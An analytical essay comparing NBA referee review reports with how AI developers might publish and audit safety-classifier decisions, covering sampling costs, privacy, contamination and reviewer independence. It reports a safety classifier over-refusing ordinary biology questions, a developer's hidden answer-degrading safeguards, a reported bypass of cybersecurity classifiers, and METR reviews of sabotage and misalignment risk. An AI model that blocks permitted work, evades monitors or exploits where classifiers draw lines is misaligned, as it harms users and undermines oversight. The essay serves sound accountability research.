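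Covering every play of every game would take a lot of work. The 26,822 plays that The Pudding counted came from 4,297 minutes of basketball, or about six a minute. At that rate, a full game would have 300 entries and a regular season about 369,000, compared with 6,277 in 2015-16. The true number might be lower, since the end of a close game is unusually busy. League staff already grade all 48 minutes privately, as KSL reported, so the extra work would be checking each verdict to a public standard, writing a comment and attaching a clip. If that took five minutes a play, the work would take about 31,000 hours a season, or 17 full-time jobs.

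Random sampling would take much less work. After each game, the league could pick one two-minute stretch at random and publish a report on it, in addition to the reports on close finishes. The sample would include about 15,000 plays a season, drawn from every quarter and from one-sided games as well as close ones. Each stretch would represent the 24 in a regulation game, and referees would not know during the game which minutes would be reviewed. Reviewers could still leave missed fouls off the list, which would need the same fix as the far passes.

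### What the reviewing would cost

In the worked example, the reviewers have 4,000 sampled requests and 2,000 disputed blocks to read, and about 100 cases are in both groups. If three people each spent ten minutes on every case, a report would take around 2,950 hours. Quarterly reports would need six or seven full-time reviewers. Specialists in subjects such as virology would be expensive, but a large developer could afford a team of this size.

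The number of reviews needed would hardly rise with the number of requests. The precision of an estimated percentage depends on how many cases people review and how rare the errors are, and almost not at all on how many cases the sample is drawn from. With the same error rates, a classifier that checked 100 million requests would still need 4,000 reviews.

Rarity is what makes reviewing expensive. Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20 percent of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence. For a rate *p*, a simple random sample must then contain about

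(1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

cases. For the far passes, where *p* is 1 in 2,000, that comes to 192,000. At ten minutes each, a single reading would take 32,000 hours.

AI models could do much of this reading. Pinterest used to measure violations by taking the majority verdict of three people, and Tian and colleagues report that switching to language models cut the cost by a factor of more than 30. The models also spare people from seeing a lot of disturbing material. But their errors depend on their instructions. On a test set of adult content labelled by experts, GPT-5 with one set of instructions caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than a single non-expert person, but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the harmless posts. With instructions to avoid false alarms, it wrongly flagged slightly fewer harmless posts than the person but caught 10.3 points fewer of the violations.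 Newer models may do better on both measures, but the developer would still need to record the model and instructions used for each report, because a change in either could otherwise look like a change in the classifier.

People would have to check both what the models flag and what they overlook. Suppose a model reads 200,000 of the far passes, 100 of which are real misses, and flags 90 of those misses along with 1 percent of the harmless requests. People read all of the roughly 2,100 flagged cases and confirm the 90. The developer also mixes in some requests that experts know to be harmful, to measure how many misses the model overlooks, and the model catches nine in ten of them. Adjusting for that rate again gives an estimate of 480 far misses. The interval for the share caught by the classifier shrinks from 79-93 percent to roughly 90-91 percent, if the other groups' figures are taken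 as exact.

That precision depends on the planted requests being as hard to spot as the real misses. If the model catches only half of the real ones, there are 864 far misses, and the classifier caught 88 percent. People could read another 2,000 requests that the model cleared. They would probably find no misses, but that would not rule out about 1,400 more, in which case the classifier would have caught only 83 percent. The developer could publish the narrow range with its assumption, and give 83 percent for readers who don't trust the model.

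## What can be shown of a safety decision

Each entry in a Last Two Minute report links to a video of the play, so fans can watch it and disagree with the verdict. The league reveals no secrets by showing a play that a whole arena has already seen. But an AI developer that published 4,000 reviewed requests could show people with bad intent which requests get through, expose users' private conversations, and give later models the answers to cases that people might use to test them.

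### Safeguards that users could not see

A list of blocked and allowed requests also shows roughly where the developer draws the line. Wrongly allowed requests are the riskiest to publish, but a reader can sometimes compare even two correct verdicts on similar requests and see which detail made the difference. Nobody seems to have measured how much such a list would help an attacker. The nearest evidence is from June 2026, when Anthropic briefly hid some safety decisions from the users they affected.

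Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It said in its launch post that Claude Opus 4.8 would instead handle requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at copying the model, and that users would see a notice each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post left out a fourth category, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety. This category covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them.

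Willison preserved the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to it, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards.

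*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called the secrecy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while weakening it for everyone else.

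The next day Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software that connects directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so Howard's objection still stood. The company defended it by citing national security and its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

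#### Why hiding a safeguard can make it narrower

In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." People who see a notice know that the classifier reacted, and they can use that when they try again. The developer therefore has to block a wider band of requests around the ones it wants to stop than it would if people got no clear signal. Anthropic said that invisible safeguards had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives", and it warned that users might see more false positives after the change. In the revised passage of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says that it put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision later.

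As an invented example, suppose Anthropic wants to weaken its answers to 100 requests in a million. A hidden safeguard might catch those and 200 harmless ones, while a visible safeguard might have to catch 900 harmless ones to be as hard to evade. The hidden safeguard has fewer false positives, but the people who sent the 200 harmless requests get a poor answer without knowing why, and everyone else has to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

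Users also can't complain about safeguards they don't know are there. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that complaints about earlier classifiers had helped Anthropic make them more precise, and that hidden safeguards would end this feedback. After the reversal, one commenter on the essay described a fallback that happened while they were checking possibly faulty maths in a machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would have missed the fallback without the notice.

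When blocks are visible, outsiders can also count them. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester asked the model 120 ordinary exam questions. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. If the safeguards had been hidden, the tester would have had to infer from the quality of the answers which ones Anthropic had weakened.

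#### From live notices to past verdicts

A live notice responds immediately to whatever the user types, as often as the user likes. A quarterly report contains a fixed set of old cases that other people wrote, and the classifier may have changed since then. The report should therefore be much less useful to an attacker, although a written reason can reveal more than a notice without one.

The episode shows that Anthropic thought visible safeguards had a real downside, and that many of its most expert users would rather see a block than get a secretly worse answer. It doesn't show how large that downside is. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published false positive counts from before and after the change, and the hidden version lasted only days. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if hiding safeguards makes them more robust, Anthropic didn't hide the ones against cyberattacks,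 which seem more important. Nobody has tested whether publishing past verdicts makes a classifier easier to defeat.

### The safety margin

A few weeks later Anthropic published a good deal about which requests it blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the purpose of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block. Because of the margin, a request that narrowly gets past a classifier is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and kept a margin when it revised the biology classifier in August.

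Anthropic also listed examples of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with four categories of request:

| Category | Intended treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block | Writing ransomware |
| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users | Testing a company's defences by breaking in |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin | Testing encryption protocols for research |
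| Benign | Allow | Debugging, analysing logs |

These published examples are evidence that not every detail of a safety rule needs to be secret. Anthropic evidently judged that they would be of little use to attackers, and a reviewer can use them to assess a decision. Blocking a debugging question is an error by the company's own list. For a request in the low-risk category, the list doesn't show whether the block was an error, because Anthropic may have meant to block it.

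The examples describe what the classifiers should do, not where they fail. Anthropic's openness therefore supports the case for publishing rules and reasons, but it is little evidence for or against publishing misses.

### Users' conversations

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li 2026) used language models with web search to examine the 125 interviews with scientists. It found that 24 of the scientists had discussed published work, and identified the specific work in six cases. Where the work was a single-author thesis, finding it also identified the scientist. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

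According to Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026), *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tried another method on 33 of the scientists and identified nine. Wen and Li then searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. At that rate, a safety report that printed 1,000 conversations would expose about 34 people. Most chats probably reveal less than an interview about someone's work, but some blocked requests will reveal more. A virologist's question about an unpublished experiment, for example, might narrow its source to a handful of laboratories.

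Removing names is weak protection. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew who each interview was about. They then masked the names in a sample of interviews whose subjects models could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of the sample. The figure would be lower for ordinary users, because the people in the sample had a public presence and the models could already identify them.

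Rewriting the text protects privacy better than removing identifiers, but not well enough. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who knows three facts about somebody and wants to learn the rest from a cleaned-up dataset. The attacker could infer 74 percent of the original information after standard removal of identifiers, and 48 percent when a language model wrote new text modelled on the originals. A stricter method, which adds mathematical noise, gave the best protection, but on a medical exam the resulting patient notes were less useful than no notes at all.

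### Cases that later models have read

Language models learn from text on the web, so a published review could end up in the training data of the next model or classifier. Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the test because the scores increasingly depended on how much of it a model had seen.

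Training a model on a test can raise its score on that test substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a small model, one trained on ordinary examples and the other on a similar amount of material that included six complete tests, each repeated three times. The first copy averaged 42.5 percent on those tests, and the second averaged 53.3 percent.

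A published safety review would be unusually good training material, because it contains the request, the right decision and the reason. A developer should learn from its mistakes, so training on these cases is fine, but also using them to measure progress would be misleading. Suppose 300 of 1,000 published blocks were wrong and the next classifier has memorised all the verdicts. It will make no errors on those cases, but 28 percent of its blocks on new requests might still be wrong.

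The random samples described earlier mostly avoid this, because a developer can't train a classifier on requests that users haven't sent yet. Public tests are more exposed, since they reuse the same questions for years. AI reviewers are too, because they might repeat published human verdicts on old cases and so appear to agree with people more than they do on new ones.

### Five levels of disclosure

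A developer can choose how much of each case to publish:

| Level | What a reader can check | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Full text** | Whether the verdict is right | All three |
| **Paraphrase** | Whether the verdict fits the description, but not whether the description is fair | Unusual details may identify the user or show where the line lies, and models can still learn the case |
| **Rule and reason only** | Whether the reason fits the rule, and whether the reasons are consistent | Detailed reasons may show where the line lies |
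| **Counts only** | Error rates and trends, but no verdicts | A high count of misses may show where the classifier is weak |
| **Full record to a confidential auditor** | Only what the auditor publishes | Someone may leak the record |

Paraphrasing protects less than it appears to, both for privacy and against models training on test questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats a reworded test question as the same leak as the original, and cites an experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a fairly small model's test results to GPT-4's level.

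Confidential auditors already exist in a related field. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. Anthropic let METR read five passages removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they learn whether the missing text matters, which they couldn't tell from the redactions alone.

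#### Three cases

One of the questions Fable 5 blocked in the anonymous test was about natural selection in giraffes. The other two cases are invented. In the first, a researcher asks why one step in growing a virus keeps failing, and names the virus, the equipment and an unpublished project, and the classifier blocks the request. In the second, a grader gives a model's essay 4 out of 10 on a published test, and the developer thinks it deserves 7.

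| | Giraffe question | Laboratory request | Essay grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full text** | Anyone can see that the block was wrong, and the risk is tiny | Experts could judge it, but it may identify the researcher or help an attacker | Readers can mark the essay themselves, but later models can learn from it |
| **Paraphrase** | Almost as good | Too vague to judge without the risky details | Nearly useless, since the mark depends on the writing |
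| **Rule and reason only** | Convincing if the rule allows school biology | Shows which rule mattered, but not whether the request broke it | Shows which criterion cost the essay marks, but not whether it deserved to lose them |
| **Counts only** | One wrong block | One disputed block | One disputed grade |
| **Confidential auditor** | Unnecessary | A virologist can check the whole exchange | Useful while the test still uses the question |

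The three cases call for different levels of disclosure. The developer can publish the giraffe question in full. For the laboratory request, it could publish the rule and a brief reason and give the rest to an auditor. It could show the essay only to an auditor at first, then publish it in full once the question is no longer used in the test.

The developer should assign levels by subject before anyone reviews the cases. Otherwise it could publish the verdicts that make it look good and find safety reasons for withholding the others. Every case should also keep a numbered entry with its grade, so that readers can check the totals. Suppose a report covers 1,000 blocks and withholds the text of 300. Readers can examine the other 700 themselves. If an auditor regrades a random 100 of the 300 and disagrees with the reviewers on eight, that suggests about 24 of the 300 verdicts are doubtful.

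### Delay, consent and held-back cases

A delay gives the developer time to repair a weakness before describing it. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic discussed the report in general terms on 30 June, after training a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. But another developer's classifier may still have the same weakness, and dangerous information in an answer remains dangerous however long the developer waits. Waiting can even increase the risk to privacy. Li warns that scientists in the interviews may become easier to identify as they publish the work they described.

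The developer could also ask users for permission to publish their cases. Anthropic's interviewees had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and the company told Li that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet Anthropic's script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Someone could reasonably agree to publication on that basis without expecting a language model to identify them. Users also can't consent for the relatives, patients or colleagues they mention.

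Including only cases whose users consent to publication would also distort the sample. In the earlier example, 6,000 of 20,000 blocks were wrong. If half of the wrongly blocked users consented but only a tenth of the others did, 3,000 of the 4,400 publishable cases would be wrong blocks, or 68 percent instead of 30. The developer would have to calculate its error rates from every sampled case and use consent only to decide which texts to print.

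*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends holding back some test questions to guard against contamination. A developer could keep a random part of its reviewed cases secret and compare each new classifier's results on the secret and published cases. A much better result on the published cases would suggest memorisation. Such a gap doesn't always appear. On *GIM* (2026), a test with public and private questions, the scores of 47 model configurations on the two halves correlated at about 0.97, with no sign that any model had gained from seeing the public half.

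Holding cases back solves only part of the problem. Angulo and colleagues list four other ways a model's score can overstate its ability. Its training data may have included the source of a question, the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, or many questions with the same pattern, or it may have found the answers during the test. To check whether a model relies on a familiar pattern, reviewers can change details that shouldn't matter, such as names and numbers, and see whether its decisions change. If a classifier allows the giraffe question but blocks the same question about antelopes, it has probably learned the published case and not the rule.

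## Who reviews, and who can challenge the review

When a developer withholds part of its evidence, readers depend on reviewers who have seen all of it, so they need to know who employs those reviewers, what the reviewers know about the subject, and whether anyone can overrule them. The NBA employs both the referees and the people who grade them, and it seems to have no formal procedure for contesting a published grade.

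### What the referees asked for

When the referees' union called for an end to the reports in June 2016, it also listed the changes it wanted if the league kept them. According to the union's statement, printed by Scouting the Refs, referee operations staff write the first version, then league operations staff edit it and have the final say. The union asked who these staff were, what qualified them and why they changed verdicts.

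It wanted the league to name the reviewers, publish their qualifications, and use only people with long officiating experience. It wanted the reviewers to interpret the rules as the league instructs referees to, because review comments often contradicted those instructions. It also wanted a forum where people could challenge a verdict. A columnist in The Washington Times (2016) supported these demands but doubted that an appeal would settle much. He wrote that on a hard collision, five officials out of ten might see a foul by the attacker and the other five a foul by the defender.

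In March 2017 the league announced the results of a six-month review of its officiating. The Washington Times (2017) listed the changes, which included an advisory council with a retired general and a former education secretary, a better process for teams to ask about plays, and a postgame survey for coaches. The league also said it had begun printing referees' names beside their calls in the play-by-play record, but none of the listed changes named the reviewers or gave referees a way to appeal.

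A year later the union complained on Twitter that analysts "without officiating experience" were judging plays by different protocols. The league replied that it trains reviewers to rate plays as officials are instructed to call them, and that former officials and senior basketball staff approve the verdicts, according to theScore's *NBA office, referees disagree on facts regarding L2M protocol* (2018). This partly answered the question about qualifications, but the league still gave no names.

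The argument began when a player took slightly more than five seconds to throw the ball in, and the reviewers graded the play an incorrect non-call. The union said that it had timed the excess with a stopwatch at a couple of tenths of a second, and that the referee had counted with his arm, as the league teaches. NBC Sports (2018) sided with the reviewers because the throw took too long, and suggested giving referees digital timers. But the reviewers left many such plays ungraded in those years, and an appeal could at least have made them explain why they graded this one.

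### The Booker fine

Phoenix Suns guard Devin Booker got a technical foul in the third quarter of a playoff loss to the Oklahoma City Thunder on 22 April 2026. Arizona Sports reported that after the game he criticised the referee James Williams by name, questioned the integrity of the sport and insinuated that an opponent had talked a referee into the call. The next day the league withdrew the technical foul as "improperly assessed" and fined Booker $35,000 for criticising the officials, according to AP's *Suns guard Devin Booker fined $35,000 for public criticism of officials*. The call came too early in the game for a Last Two Minute report.

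The two decisions are compatible, since a referee can make an honest mistake. The league said that an investigation with interviews and video review had found "no basis to any claim of bias or misconduct", according to Sports Illustrated. The investigation may have been thorough, but the league gave the public only one sentence about it. The league also employs Williams, judged his call, investigated the accusation against him and punished the accuser.

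The league also fined Houston's coach, Ime Udoka, $25,000 two days after the loss to Denver, Front Office Sports reported, although its own report had supported him. The errors it listed were two fouls wrongly called on Houston defenders, which gave Denver free throws, and a shove on a Houston player that the referees missed. Udoka had also called the crew chief "starstruck", so the league could say it was punishing him for attacking a referee's motives, not for complaining about the calls.

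*Correcting the Call*, a law student's essay in the UB Law Sports Forum, proposes that the league automatically reconsider a fine whenever it admits that the disputed call was wrong. That could encourage people to accuse referees of bias and hope the call turns out to be wrong. A better rule might let anyone say a call was wrong, and have someone outside the league office decide whether an accusation of bias was unfounded.

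AI developers have comparable power over critics who use their products. If a researcher tests a classifier and publishes its mistakes, the developer can close the researcher's account. The team that built the classifier should have no part in that decision.

### Panels, boards and dispute bodies

Other organisations put more distance between the reviewer and the decider.

| | Who reviews | Effect of a reversal | What the public sees |
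|---|---|---|---|
| **NBA reviewers** | League staff | None | Each verdict, without reviewers' names |
| **Key Match Incidents panel** | Three former players or coaches, one person from the league and one from the refereeing body | None on the result | Totals from the league, and single verdicts through the press |
| **Oversight Board** | Outside experts, paid from a trust that Meta funds | Meta must restore or remove the post | Full written decisions in the cases it selects |
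| **EU dispute bodies** | Organisations certified by national regulators | The platform may refuse to comply | Mostly totals |

#### The Premier League's panel

The clubs of the Premier League, England's top football division, created the Key Match Incidents panel in 2022 so that the refereeing body would stop producing its own performance figures. The panel meets weekly and votes twice on each incident, according to BBC Sport. It votes first on the referee's decision and then on that of the video assistant referee (VAR), who watches replays and should intervene only when the referee has made a clear and obvious mistake. When Newcastle's Dan Burn stood on an opponent's foot, all five members thought the referee should have given a penalty, but only three thought the mistake was clear enough for the VAR to intervene. The two votes distinguish wrong decisions from clearly wrong ones, which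 the NBA's grades do not do.

The panel found 25 VAR errors in the 2025-26 season, up from 18 the season before. In 20 cases the VAR should have intervened and didn't, in three the VAR intervened wrongly, and in two the referee wrongly rejected the VAR's advice. The vote on the VAR was 3-2 in nine of the 23 cases where the VAR was at fault. If one member had switched sides in each of those nine, the total would have been 16, lower than the previous season's. The total could also have been higher if members had switched sides on decisions the panel narrowly upheld, which the published list omits.

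The Premier League calls the panel independent, although the league and the refereeing body fill two of the five seats. Those two members can't outvote the other three, but they can decide a case when the other three disagree, and BBC Sport's list doesn't show how each member voted. According to the Miami Herald, no official channel publishes the panel's findings during the season. The league has released some totals. In the first 20 rounds of 2024-25, for example, the panel judged that referees got 87 percent of decisions right before any VAR review. The NBA therefore publishes more about individual decisions, although its reviewers are less independent than the Premier League's.

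#### Meta's board and the European bodies

Meta's Oversight Board reviews a few of the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a post but can reject its policy advice. The board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has decided, but it picks difficult or important cases from a very large number of appeals, so that rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong. Meta often reverses its decision as soon as the board asks about a post, which suggests that an outside reviewer can improve a decision before ruling on it.

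Under the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union can take a dispute with an online platform to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the closed cases, compared with the 30 percent that platforms reverse themselves. The outside bodies may be fairer, but people who pursue a second complaint probably also have stronger cases.

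These bodies could have the opposite bias to the NBA's reviewers and favor users, because users choose which body to approach. A body that seldom agreed with them might attract few cases. The platform usually pays the fees when it loses, and users pay little or nothing, so people who could not afford to go to court can still use the procedure.

Neither arrangement could handle all of an AI developer's appeals. Anthropic alone received more than 200 times as many appeals in the first half of 2026 as the number of disputes the Commission counted. The right to use a dispute body, like the Commission's database, applies to online platforms, so it may not cover ChatGPT. An outside body reviewing AI developers' decisions would have to leave most appeals to the developer and check a sample.

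### A public verdict on private evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its reviews assess the company's overall case for safety, not single decisions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about how its training might make models' written reasoning harder to monitor.

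A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR based this "relatively lightweight" review only on the internal version of the report, which included the withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

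#### When criticism counts for more than praise

A reader who can't see the evidence has to consider how likely the reviewer was to reach the same verdict if the company's claim were false. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a monitoring system works, and a reviewer examines it privately. The figures are invented:

| | Demanding reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
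| Chance of endorsing a system that works | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of endorsing a system that doesn't | 20% | 80% |
| Reader's confidence after an endorsement | 80% | 54% |
| Reader's confidence after a criticism | 20% | 20% |

The lenient reviewer's endorsement is very weak evidence that a system is good, because a bad system would probably have received one too. In this example, though, the lenient reviewer's criticism is as damaging as the demanding reviewer's, because someone so easily satisfied rarely objects.

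This matters for METR because some people doubt its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. If those ties make METR lenient, readers should discount its agreement that the risk was low much more than its complaint about the monitoring.

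Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews in secret, readers can't know how many unfavourable ones it has stopped. The company could promise to announce any veto.

#### What redactions hide

Anthropic did use its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers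 can't check METR's interpretation against that evidence, so they have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

A reviewer with access can still correct a misleading public statement. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the estimate was so close to two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible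 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but could judge for themselves what the evidence means. They could also tell which investigators were competent, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also thinks that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify.

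Reviews of single decisions are easier to check, because whether a particular request broke a written rule is a much narrower question than whether a catastrophe is unlikely. Two auditors can grade the same 200 blocked requests separately and publish how often they disagreed, even if they can't publish the requests.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement sets dates for voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

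The terms that Reuters describes do not mention reviews of individual blocks, bans or grades. They concern internal controls, the procedures by which a company checks itself. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor a month before the standards are set.

An audit of internal controls could still help someone disputing a ban. The auditor might check whether the company has an appeal procedure, whether staff follow it and whether the person who imposed the ban also decides the appeal. Auditors often test a procedure on a sample of cases, and the same sample could provide an overturn rate. But a company can follow its procedure and still reach the wrong decision, so the auditor would need instructions to regrade the sampled decisions and permission to publish the result.

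### When a model reviews a model

If models do much of the reviewing, their independence matters too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR assessed in October, already contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may find real gaps, but Claude is a product of the company under review.

A model reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the grader it is checking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design shared more errors, but larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies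 made them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. Some apparent favouritism is justified, since a strong model's own answer may be better. To separate justified from unjustified favouritism, Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was correct, but when their own answer was wrong, they were especially likely to prefer it anyway. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

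Newer models may behave differently, but the 2026 studies of legal grading described earlier suggest that the problem has not disappeared. In those studies, models tended to share one reading where people disagreed.

Shared mistakes can even make a report look better. In this invented example, a grader marks 1,000 answers as pass or fail and gets 100 wrong. Two possible reviewers are equally accurate, each wrong about 100 answers, but one makes its mistakes independently and the other shares 60 of the grader's:

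| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's mistakes found | 90 | 40 |
| Correct grades wrongly disputed | 90 | 40 |
| Agreement with the grader | 82% | 92% |

The reviewer with shared errors finds fewer than half as many of the grader's mistakes, yet the developer can report ten points more agreement. It also produces fewer false disputes, so staff might sincerely think it is the better tool. People would have to grade a random sample that includes answers on which the two models agree to detect the problem, because checking only the disagreements would miss the 60 shared errors.

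Using a reviewer model from another company should help somewhat, though the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it won't be enough for the strongest models. The developer could measure the overlap in errors by giving both models cases that experts have already graded and counting how often both get the same case wrong.

### How much separation is enough

Internal reviewers have advantages over outside ones. They know what instructions the grader or classifier was meant to follow and can read the entire conversation without a new privacy agreement. They can also start at once, while a European dispute body normally has 90 days to decide. If reviewers find a classifier blocking emergency questions from doctors, the people who can fix it should hear within hours.

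Expertise can also conflict with independence. The union wanted experienced officials as reviewers, but former referees may sympathise with the people they judge, and players might reasonably object. The Premier League gave most of the panel's seats to former players and coaches and one to the refereeing body. To review a disputed block on a biology request, an AI developer could combine its own classifier specialist with two virologists who have never worked for it.

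A credible report probably doesn't need a fully external review, but some parts of the review should be outside the developer's control. At a minimum, the internal reviewers should not have built or tuned the system, and their pay should not depend on its error rate. An outsider should draw the random sample and regrade part of it before seeing the internal verdicts. The outsider should also be free to publish the number of disagreements and which way they went. The developer may withhold sensitive text, but not the number of disagreements.

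The direction of the errors matters because internal reviewers could be right in most cases and still lean towards their employer. Suppose an outsider regrades 400 of 4,000 cases and disagrees with 20 of the verdicts, or only 5 percent. If 18 of those 20 had favoured the developer, chance would be a poor explanation. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 times. The outsider would need to apply the same standard of review, because a rule that favours the original decision could otherwise produce the lean by itself.

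Readers should also know who the reviewers are. Anthropic has done this for a whole safety report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, named the two employees who reviewed it internally and published their review alongside METR's. People who judge bans or weapons questions may face harassment if named, so in those cases the developer could name only the head of the review and give the others' qualifications and employers.

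Both sides of a decision should be able to challenge the verdict. A user may know that the reviewers misread a question, and the engineers responsible for the classifier may know that the reviewers applied an outdated rule, as the referees' union thought the NBA's reviewers had in 2018. Somebody who took no part in the original verdict should decide the challenge within a fixed time. The developer should keep the old verdict beside the new one in the report so that readers can count how often the reviewers were wrong.
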